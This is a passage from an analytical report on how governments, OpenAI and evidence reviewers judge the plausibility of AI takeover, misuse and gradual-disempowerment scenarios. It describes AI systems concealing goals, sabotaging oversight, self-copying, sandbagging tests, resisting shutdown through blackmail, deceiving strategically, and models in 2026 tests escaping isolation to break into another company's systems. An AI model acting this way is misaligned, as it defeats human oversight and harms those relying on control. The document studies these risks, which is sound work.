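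The house price result is more convincing than the Covid result, because the "surprising" range was about double the "plausible" one, or close to it, with both diagrams. The Covid result depends on the simple diagram, where the standard deviation of the "surprising" answers was 124,269, about three times their average, so a few people must have given enormous figures. With the complex diagram, the "surprising" range was a little narrower than the "plausible" one.

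The statistical tests were also fairly lenient. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the Covid difference between "surprising" and "plausible" and the house price difference between "plausible" and "probable" would both fall just outside the usual 5% threshold. One-sided tests are defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of both differences, but neither result is strong.

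A questionnaire at the end complicates the claim that plausibility is tied to the past. Participants rated how well eleven statements described the word they had worked with. In the "plausible" group, people who rated sound causal links highly also tended to rate a compelling story and the absence of obstacles highly. Their ratings of "has happened many times before" correlated instead with their ratings of statements about likelihood. At least some people seem able to distinguish a plausible event from a frequent one when they think about the word itself. In the "probable" group, however, ratings of the statement about past events correlated with ratings of the statements about causes and stories.

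The participants were not experts, and they worked alone for about twenty minutes. A real exercise can last several days and involves a lot of discussion, and nobody knows whether one word would still matter after that.

The larger problem is that people can give a more extreme number without imagining a new kind of event. Someone who raises her top house price from £310,000 to £400,000 has imagined more of what she already expected. The researchers also supplied the causes. Their complex Covid diagram for the high outcome included a vaccine-resistant variant, so participants didn't have to think of one. Asking for surprising values might lead a group to raise its figure for office automation from 60% to 90%, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would lead anyone to suggest that AI systems might seize power.

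### Thirty-two futures cut to five

The UK government has screened AI scenarios in this way and published its method. In 2023, the Government Office for Science developed the scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) by drawing on more than 70 experts and combining workshops with a systematic check of which outcomes could occur together.

The team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each, they described two "plausible but extreme" outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. They tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting.

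Ruling out one pair of outcomes in the middle step removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way (2³ = 8). The plausibility test was informal. A scenario passed if the experts "generally felt" that it could happen.

Even so, the screening left room for dramatic change. Two of the five scenarios had the highest level of capability, "Initial AGI", an early form of artificial general intelligence, which the office defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. Initial AGI could improve itself and set its own goals. In one of the two scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, such systems were also openly available, although the experts thought high capability fitted best with tight control by large companies. The consistency check evidently did not remove everything the experts found unlikely.

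Superintelligence was not among the final five scenarios. The office described an AI system that repeatedly improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks, and listed it as a "wildcard", an outcome it considered possible but not likely by 2030. It suggested that policymakers could use wildcards as shocks to test their plans. The idea therefore stayed in the document, but less prominently and without its own narrative.

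The Government Office for Science said that its scenarios were not predictions and chose them for plausibility, but it kept wildcards separate because they were unlikely. That reason is a judgment of probability, which fits the suspicion of Derbyshire and colleagues that people who set out to judge plausibility often end up judging likelihood.

### The take-off scenario of 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced its earlier set of scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which uses broadly the same method but treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty. At the highest level of capability the report considers, AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities.

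One of the five new scenarios, Take-Off, includes AI this capable. AI that does AI research sets off rapid rounds of self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems surpass human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During training, the leading system acquired goals its developers don't know about. It conceals them, sabotages work that could limit its autonomy and gains control of critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials dismiss the concerns because the United States is in an arms race with China. The office adds that, in the most extreme case, such systems could threaten human existence by 2040.

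*Take-Off* shares much with *AI 2027*, including the leaked memo, the sabotage and the race. It also combines rapid economic growth with unemployment above recession levels, a pairing that a check based on past economies could easily have ruled out.

The table compares the two high-capability scenarios from 2023 with two from 2026. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a high score for access means advanced AI is widely available.

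| Scenario | Set | Capability | Access | Safety | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 2023 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2023 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Take-Off | 2026 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 2026 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The office says that both of the high-capability scenarios from 2023 had already covered misaligned AI, and that Take-Off defines it more clearly. The bigger change in 2026 was in capability. Self-improvement that carried AI past human experts had appeared only as a wildcard in 2023, but a slightly less extreme version was now one of the five main scenarios.

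In between, leading models had become able to complete much longer software tasks. The Government Office for Science cites estimates by the evaluation group METR that the longest tasks these models could complete about half the time rose from ones that take people about 4 minutes in March 2024 to ones that take them 12 hours in February 2026. It was reasonable to treat a take-off as more plausible after such a rise. But the scenario entered the main set after the trend had started to point towards it, when officials had less time to prepare. Critics of plausibility judgments would predict this pattern, although a single revision can't show whether the office was slow or followed the evidence.

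The revision also removed the combination of the highest capability with open access, which appears in none of the 2026 scenarios. Open Frontier has open access, but its AI progress slows. The office explains that it merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because the two overlapped, so it did not reject the combination as implausible. This still leaves a gap for anyone planning against misuse, since one of the worst cases is a world in which anyone can download the most powerful AI. The office encourages policymakers to develop more specific stories of their own from the set, so they can fill the gap if they notice it.

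Recent events had, if anything, made high capability without tight control easier to imagine. In 2023 the experts linked high capability to tight control partly because the best models needed so much computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, according to the Government Office for Science, had cost a fraction as much to train as its Western competitors. China has since led the world in models that anyone can download.

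### Why planners screen anyway

The strongest reason to screen is the number of possible scenarios. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each give 64 combinations. Counting each score on the 2026 set's five-point scale as a separate outcome gives 15,625 (5⁶). If a team needs half a day to test a policy against one scenario, five scenarios take two and a half days and 64 take more than six working weeks. Anyone with limited time, including AI developers deciding which risks to track, has to leave something out.

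Planners may also worry about losing their audience. An official who finds one scenario ridiculous may stop listening to the others, and Shell's participants lost interest in futures they considered unlikely. The Government Office for Science seems aware of the problem, since it tells readers that they must suspend some disbelief to get value from scenarios.

At least one department, the Department of Health and Social Care, was willing to use Take-Off. It chose the scenario as one of three for testing its own plans, and left out the two in which AI progress slows down. It assumed highly capable AI as a baseline because it wanted to know how the health system would cope with it. If AI progress stalls, the department will have done less to prepare for that than for a take-off.

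Planners also keep implausible assumptions when they are useful. The 2023 set assumes that the UK government introduces no new AI policies before 2030, even though the Government Office for Science says "it is implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing". The assumption lets officials test their own policies against each scenario. A planner could likewise keep an abrupt change that she finds hard to believe if it would expose a weakness that the other scenarios don't.

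Screening does the least harm when planners separate contradictions from combinations that merely conflict with present conditions. They lose nothing by deleting a contradiction, but when they delete the other kind they assume that present conditions will last, and they could write down which ones. A group that ruled out powerful, openly available AI in 2023 might have written "training will stay expensive". Two years later, it would have known to revisit that decision.

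## How AI developers and evidence reviewers test for plausibility

Like scenario planners, AI developers can imagine far more dangers than they can monitor. OpenAI has published its rule for choosing which ones to monitor, and one condition is that the danger be "plausible". That condition is fairly easy to meet, but researchers who grade the evidence for AI dangers use the same word for a much harder test.

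### OpenAI's five criteria

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is the framework's second version, the company tests its models for a dangerous capability and prepares safeguards if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from advanced AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of a model can closely track the potential for that harm.
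3. Severe: a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how the harm would come about, ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Net new: without advanced AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of around 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

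The first criterion uses "plausible" in the pathway sense. It sets no minimum probability and requires no precedent, so almost any carefully written AI catastrophe scenario would pass. But OpenAI also applies the framework to any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold, where the word seems to refer to likelihood.

OpenAI says its criteria drew partly on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. Such borrowing is sensible, but it could carry a blind spot from one company's rules into another's.

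Capabilities that meet all five criteria become Tracked Categories. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Capabilities that fall short but still worry OpenAI become Research Categories, for which it tries to develop better threat models and tests. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report from November 2026, still covers the same three tracked areas.

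### Which criterion keeps a scenario out

OpenAI applies the criteria to capabilities, not whole scenarios, but readers can also compare each kind of scenario with the wording of the criteria. The table shows one way to do this.

| Criterion | Misuse (a novice makes a pathogen) | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | In part | No |
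| Severe | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Net new | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | Only in its late stages |

The misuse scenario meets all the criteria. OpenAI tests how well a model can help with each of five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, including with questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. The outcome is net new if AI lets people with only basic training make these weapons, even though biological weapons are much older than AI.

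The risk of AI takeover is hard to measure. A system that seized power would probably need to carry out long plans unaided, copy itself and resist shutdown, underperform in tests on purpose, and undermine the safeguards around it. OpenAI classes all four abilities as Research Categories, a label it generally gives to capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. Deliberate underperformance is especially hard to measure because a model that is good at it will appear to lack the ability.

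Gradual disempowerment fails more than one of OpenAI's criteria. A test of a single model before release can't show how far a country will come to depend on thousands of them. OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts deaths, injuries and economic damage, and people could lose their influence without any of these, perhaps while the economy boomed. A slow harm can still meet the fifth criterion if nobody can undo it. Dropping the requirement that a risk be measurable would therefore admit takeover but probably still exclude gradual disempowerment.

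OpenAI's omissions from its framework suggest that the measurability requirement excludes more risks than the plausibility requirement does. The framework has five Research Categories and drops a sixth area, persuasion. OpenAI doesn't argue that any of the six lacks a causal pathway to severe harm. For nuclear weapons, it explains that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting, and adds that an attacker would struggle to obtain fissile material. The evidence is less clear for long-range autonomy and self-replication. OpenAI considers their threat models not yet "sufficiently mature", which may mean that their causal pathways still have gaps, so an objection about measurement can also be partly about plausibility.

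OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, arguing that the risk doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the answer lies with society. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed out that the first version of the framework had a threshold for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief, and that needing society's help does not excuse the company from doing its own part. He seems right about the extreme case, since a model with that much influence over people could surely cause severe harm. OpenAI's reasoning is stronger for ordinary propaganda. The omission also matters for gradual disempowerment, because persuasive AI is one way people could lose control over culture and politics.

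### A tracked danger with no precedent

OpenAI's plausibility test can include unprecedented dangers, though critics of plausibility judgments would expect such a test to discard them. OpenAI put AI self-improvement on its tracked list when no AI system had ever taken over its developer's research. The company chose it because a sudden acceleration could happen too fast for the people overseeing the system to keep up. More generally, OpenAI defines Critical, the higher of its two danger levels, as a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent".

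Until 2025, OpenAI grouped self-improvement with long-range autonomy and self-replication in a category called Model Autonomy. That year it split the category and, of the three, tracked only self-improvement. Self-improvement stands out partly because it can be measured in calendar time. A model reaches the Critical level if it produces an advance as large as the one between two earlier OpenAI models, o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 (about four weeks instead of twenty), and keeps up that pace for several months.

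High, the lower level in OpenAI's self-improvement category, is roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. According to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first publicly released model at that level in November 2026. By then the company had tracked self-improvement as a separate category for nineteen months. If it had demanded a precedent in 2025, it might have had no threshold to compare the model with. An abrupt change can evidently pass a plausibility test based on a pathway rather than a resemblance to the past, provided that someone also finds a way to measure it.

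### A list set by regulators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that developers must assess, including loss of control. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets this code and a Californian law. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

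In this document OpenAI defines systemic risk as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which omits the word "plausible". "Foreseeable" resembles the pathway test, while "material" presumably means big enough to matter. The threshold for harm is also far lower. The definition includes a model's contribution to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.

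Persuasion is back on the list as manipulation, and takeover is back as loss of control. Both are still hard to measure. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", and says the same of its risk levels for loss of control other than self-improvement. It would rather monitor for manipulation after a model's release than test for it beforehand. But difficulty of measurement is no longer a reason to drop a danger from the list, and the company has to explain what it will do instead of measuring it.

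OpenAI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition largely leaves out gradual disempowerment. If a society handed most of its decisions to models that anyone could in principle switch off, few of the resulting problems would count as loss of control.

### Grading the evidence

A company can show that a pathway exists without showing that any AI system could follow it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that AI systems could follow such a pathway. They define plausibility by the quality of the evidence and which way it points. Glette-Iversen and colleagues, whom they cite, say plausibility should also express likelihood, but Uuk and colleagues omit this because they think exact probabilities would be hard to justify.

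They picked out eight properties that writers on takeover consider important, such as strategic deception and resistance to shutdown, and chose 19 studies that test for them. Some studies covered several properties, which made 25 assessments. For each one, three raters asked about three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity: does the test measure the property it claims to measure?
- Content validity: does it cover the whole property or only a part?
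- External validity: would the result hold outside the experiment?

Each kind received a mark of "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", usually by majority vote. A single "insufficient" makes a study "speculative", whatever it found. Otherwise, two or more marks of "reasonable" make the property "highly plausible" if the study found it and "highly implausible" if it didn't. With fewer than two, the property is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

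Reviewers assessed six studies of situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. A model that knows it is in a test could behave well until the test ends. The reviewers rated the best study, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), "reasonable" for construct and content validity and "caution" for external validity. Its plausibility rating was "highly implausible" because the models failed its tasks. Two other studies were rated "weakly implausible" and two "weakly plausible". The sixth was rated "speculative" because models may recognise a published test only from having seen it in training.

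The two favourable studies rule out "highly implausible" as an overall verdict, and Uuk and colleagues settled on "weakly implausible". The verdict was close to "speculative", which under their rules applies when there is roughly equal weak evidence on both sides, because three studies were unfavourable and two favourable. The table lists all eight verdicts and shows how stricter or more lenient marking would change each one.

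| Property | Assessments | Strict marking | Verdict | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting autonomously | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Gaming its reward | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
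| Resisting shutdown | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The marks are less reliable than their labels suggest. All three raters agreed on 60% of the marks, but 78.7% of individual ratings were "caution". If each rater had given "caution" at random at that rate, all three would have matched on that mark about 49% of the time (0.787³). Uuk and colleagues reasonably point out that a statistic designed for lopsided ratings shows substantial agreement, and that outright disagreements were rare. Still, a scale doesn't separate good studies from bad ones very well when most ratings fall in the middle.

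Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, but the step from eight verdicts to one is the least satisfying part of their review. They describe the eight properties they rated as necessary contributors to loss of control. If every property really is necessary, the overall rating should be no higher than the lowest one, and situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible". They avoid this problem by declining to combine the properties, since nobody has a validated model of how the properties interact. "Weakly plausible" therefore summarizes the state of the evidence across the eight properties, none of which was rated higher, and is not a finding about the whole chain of events.

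The review appeared in October 2026 but covers AI systems only up to mid-2025. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and Mowshowitz considers even the earlier model highly aware. At least the part of the "weakly implausible" verdict that concerns test awareness now looks out of date. Uuk and colleagues expected such changes, and ask readers to treat their verdicts as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk.

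They also left out passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer oversee them. This is their closest term for gradual disempowerment, so the "weakly plausible" judgment applies to takeover but not to the slower scenario.

### Evidence that nobody can responsibly gather

None of the 25 assessments received a rating of "reasonable" for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no assessment of the most dangerous behaviour ever could. The most convincing way to prove that a model would escape its developer, copy itself across the internet and resist removal would be to let it try. Responsible researchers instead test models in a sealed environment with invented companies and fake credentials, so reviewers correctly mark their studies down as artificial.

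The scoring rules offer a way around this limit, because "reasonable" marks for construct and content validity are enough for a "highly plausible" verdict. But content validity can run into the same limit. Uuk and colleagues give, as one example of insufficient coverage, a self-replication test that covers isolated subtasks but never the whole process. A careful laboratory would refuse to run the whole process under realistic conditions.

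Negative evidence may be easier to obtain, because a model that fails a simplified test would probably fail the real task too, while a model that passes may do so only because the test was simple. The only study in the review that reached a "highly" verdict in either direction was negative. Treating failure as evidence of inability assumes that the model performed as well as it could, which becomes riskier to assume as models get better at recognising tests.

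Dangers with simpler causes look better supported because they are easier to test. Researchers can check whether a model helps a novice through a laboratory procedure without anyone making a pathogen. But an AI takeover would depend on a model having several properties at once, and most studies test them one at a time. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk. This advice is reasonable, but people could use it to excuse weak evidence for any fear with complicated causes. A regulator who lowers the standard for takeover should be able to name the missing experiment and explain why nobody can run it.

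Developers sometimes find evidence by accident. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes internal tests of cyber capabilities that it ran in 2026 with reduced safeguards. Its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

### What the labels protect against, and how they can mislead

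Like scenario planners, Uuk and colleagues defend plausibility tests on the ground that resources are limited. They add that too much worry about loss of control could distract regulators from more immediate and measurable harms. Developers reason similarly. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, wants to address risks "in proportion to their severity".

Grading the evidence also protects people from being misled by striking demonstrations. A report that an AI system blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down is easy to remember, and a listener may not ask whether the experimenters had left the model any other way to reach its goal. The raters considered this question and noted that in one of the two studies of resistance to shutdown, harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal. The model may therefore have been solving the problem it was given rather than protecting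 itself. Uuk and colleagues also cite researchers who compare work on scheming AI to the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into the animals' behavior.

The label "weakly plausible" may still mislead readers. Uuk and colleagues state that it does not mean unlikely, but many readers will see it in a headline or summary without that explanation. The scale runs from "highly plausible" to "highly implausible", so it looks like a scale of likelihood. "Plausible" and "probable" differed little in the experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues, so a busy official could easily read "weakly plausible" as "improbable". Nobody seems to have tested how officials read it. The label "some evidence for, all of it weak" would be harder to misread.

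Under OpenAI's first criterion, a danger is plausible if someone can describe how it might happen. Readers who learn that the company tracks a "plausible" risk may make the opposite mistake and assume the company expects it.

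## How policymakers, researchers and the public receive the three kinds of scenario

AI developers and evidence reviewers write down what they mean by "plausible", but most people who hear an AI scenario have no such definition to check it against, so features of the story itself may sway them. The table compares the three kinds of scenario on five features that could make a story easier or harder to believe.

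| Feature | Takeover | Misuse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | None, though AI systems have got past controls | Terrorist attacks and cyberattacks | Automation, but never of a whole society |
| Identifiable culprit | An AI system | A person, group or state | None |
| Datable event | Usually the seizure of power | The attack | None needed |
| Causal chain | Long, with unfamiliar steps | Short | Very long, with familiar steps |
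| Familiarity from fiction | High (robot uprisings) | High (thrillers) | Low |

These entries are rough, and a writer could change some of them by telling the story differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the last column some support by describing gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event.

If these features drive people's judgments, misuse is likely to be the easiest scenario to believe. Takeover is likely to divide audiences, because it is easy to picture but also easy to dismiss as science fiction. People are likely to accept most of the steps in gradual disempowerment but still find the ending implausible. No published experiment seems to have tested these predictions by giving similar groups of people matched versions of all three scenarios. The available surveys and experiments each cover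 one or two of the scenarios, and they ask different questions.

### Why researchers disagree about takeover

Even AI experts disagree about whether a takeover could happen. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he emailed. Two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and fewer than a tenth were AI safety researchers.

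The experts' answers formed two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Experts in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Many experts did not fit neatly into either cluster. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

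Many of the experts barely knew the main argument for takeover, "instrumental convergence", which holds that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. 63% of them had never heard of the term or knew it only by name. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% thought that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

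People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated. Connell and Keane's theory would predict this, since a listener who knows of no reason for a machine to resist shutdown has to invent one. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so the worry may have come first.

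Field tested whether reading would change the experts' minds. The 87 who reached this part of the survey each read one of four passages, including a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Their beliefs barely changed, and the passages had similar effects. With only about 22 readers per passage, Field could have missed a moderate effect.

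Some experts seem to discount takeover scenarios because they resemble fiction. Asked about the passage they had read, one complained of "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another called it a misconception that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Two comments are too few to show how common this reaction is.

Much longer discussions did not resolve experts' disagreements either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all specialists in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.12%. The groups exchanged arguments over April and May 2023, and neither moved much towards the other's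 view.

The two groups were much closer about the longer term. When they were asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The sceptics doubted that an AI catastrophe would come this century, but they evidently did not find the idea absurd. Their disagreement with the concerned group was about how fast the world changes. The institute also traced the dispute to broader differences in worldview, and found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other.

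Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in the research itself. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. Many papers instead gave dates or probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think create an impression of precision. They also criticise dramatic language, such as "going rogue" and "apocalyptic", for attracting attention that other problems may need.

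The reviewers' complaint about missing conditions is fair, because nobody can check an assumption that a paper never states. But their search terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which would tend to find the more dramatic papers. They also left out reports, books and blogs, where much of the influential work appears. Computing power and rivalry with China drive much of the plot of *AI 2027*, though it came out after their search and would not have qualified anyway. The review also did not measure how readers respond to such writing.

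### Misuse and the human culprit

National security professionals rank misuse above other threats from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) summarises a survey of 111 of them, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. Of those surveyed, 72% placed adversarial misuse of AI, such as the creation of biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats. Automated disinformation came second, according to the full report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026).

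A third of the same people expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. Two-fifths saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed 10 million or more people by 2050.

The ranking fits the prediction that misuse is the easiest scenario to believe, but only weakly supports it. People ranking threats have to weigh severity and urgency as well as likelihood. These respondents also deal with human adversaries for a living. In addition, the 72% and the 33% come from different questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI training, supported the survey.

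Repeating the survey could test how much precedent matters. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) reports that the survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and closed just before news of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure that such incidents would have influenced the answers. If people doubt takeover mainly because nothing like it has happened, more than a third of respondents should expect loss of control in the repeat. A rise would not necessarily reflect bias, since the break-in was also real evidence.

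Security professionals may find misuse easier to believe than biologists do. In a survey section for specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which 25 people answered, 70% expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapon development within three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the launch event that she hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Security professionals may picture an attacker too easily and overlook the practical obstacles, or biologists may know the obstacles well but underestimate how hard an attacker would try.

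Another group of experts rated several AI threats, including misuse and loss of control, on a common scale. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* reports that they judged how likely each threat was, within five years, to kill more than nine people or cost more than $20 million. Their top priority was AI that gives people access to dangerous capabilities, which they thought 40–50% likely to do that much harm. This comparison is fairer than the first survey's, but the low threshold favours misuse, because a single serious cyberattack can cost more than $20 million. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how the experts would compare catastrophes.

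Ordinary Americans also respond more to warnings about weapons than about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs and children did best, weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last.

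This study is the closest anyone has come to testing takeover and misuse scenarios on the same people. But Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, and someone can believe that AI might cause human extinction but see no point in a petition. The weapons messages also appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so political outlook mattered too.

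Some people who work on AI risk assume that audiences understand a scenario more easily when it has a human culprit. In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines and spending priorities, 73% of 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by AI systems. One called the human version "potentially more legible to politicians and the public", but this is a guess about audiences. The question was about where extra resources should go, so respondents may have chosen the human version because they thought it was neglected. Commenters objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and circulated memos that promoted this priority.

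None of these studies separates the effect of a human culprit from the effect of past attacks, because misuse scenarios involve both. An experiment could describe the same disaster to three groups, telling one that a terrorist caused it, another that an AI system did, and the third that it was an accident. If people found the terrorist version more plausible even for a kind of disaster that nobody has ever caused, the culprit would matter independently of precedent.

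### Gradual disempowerment

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) start by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people control them directly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content.

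AI could weaken both reasons. As it replaces human work and thought, institutions depend less on people, who then have less to bargain with. Competition can push each company or government to hand over more decisions to AI, even if nobody wants the overall result. A loss of influence in one area can spread to others, for example if companies that no longer need many workers use their profits to shape the law.

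Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence, and that this could plausibly lead to human extinction because other uses would compete for the resources people need to live. They argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to do so.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions might include manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic upheaval.

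An accumulative catastrophe ends in collapse, which gradual disempowerment does not require. The accumulative scenario also includes a datable event, such as a cyberattack that a healthier society would have survived. This may make the scenario easier to believe, though people might then blame the catastrophe on that event alone and forget the years of damage before it.

The word "gradual" may mislead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover and might last just a few years. A listener who pictures decades will assume people have far more time to notice and respond.

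The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out that response. In both, he argues, each change only reinforces the next, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and fight over AI, as they have over earlier technologies. He also suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

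Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it is weaker evidence against the eventual outcome. Resistance would work best early on, when each step still looks harmless, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people later lose the means to resist. Conflict could also speed up the process if governments used AI to defeat their opponents. Jedlička accepts that the future could branch, reverse or change abruptly, so his argument supports a wider range of scenarios rather than a reassuring one.

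Another objection is that people with obedient AI systems could ask them to help protect human influence. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that each system serves its own user, and users compete. A company's AI might correctly advise that the company will fail unless it automates faster. Much then depends on whether people can agree on limits while they still have enough power to enforce them.

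There is some evidence that people find the early steps believable. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, where 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. One of Field's experts complained that people think of catastrophe as rogue AI and overlook "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". But people who expect to lose their jobs to AI may not expect humanity to lose control of its future.

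No survey seems to have measured whether the same people accept the steps of a scenario but reject its ending. Researchers could ask people to rate how likely each step would be if the earlier ones had happened, and then how likely the outcome is. Because a long chain of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole, a low rating for the outcome would suggest an error only if it were well below what their ratings of the steps implied.

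Researchers have paid less attention to gradual scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that researchers had paid the most attention to loss of control in which AI systems actively undermine people without being told to. Dramatic scenarios may attract more interest, and they are easier to test in a laboratory.

### What the public believes and what it worries about

Critics often say that takeover scenarios distract people from the harm AI already does. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

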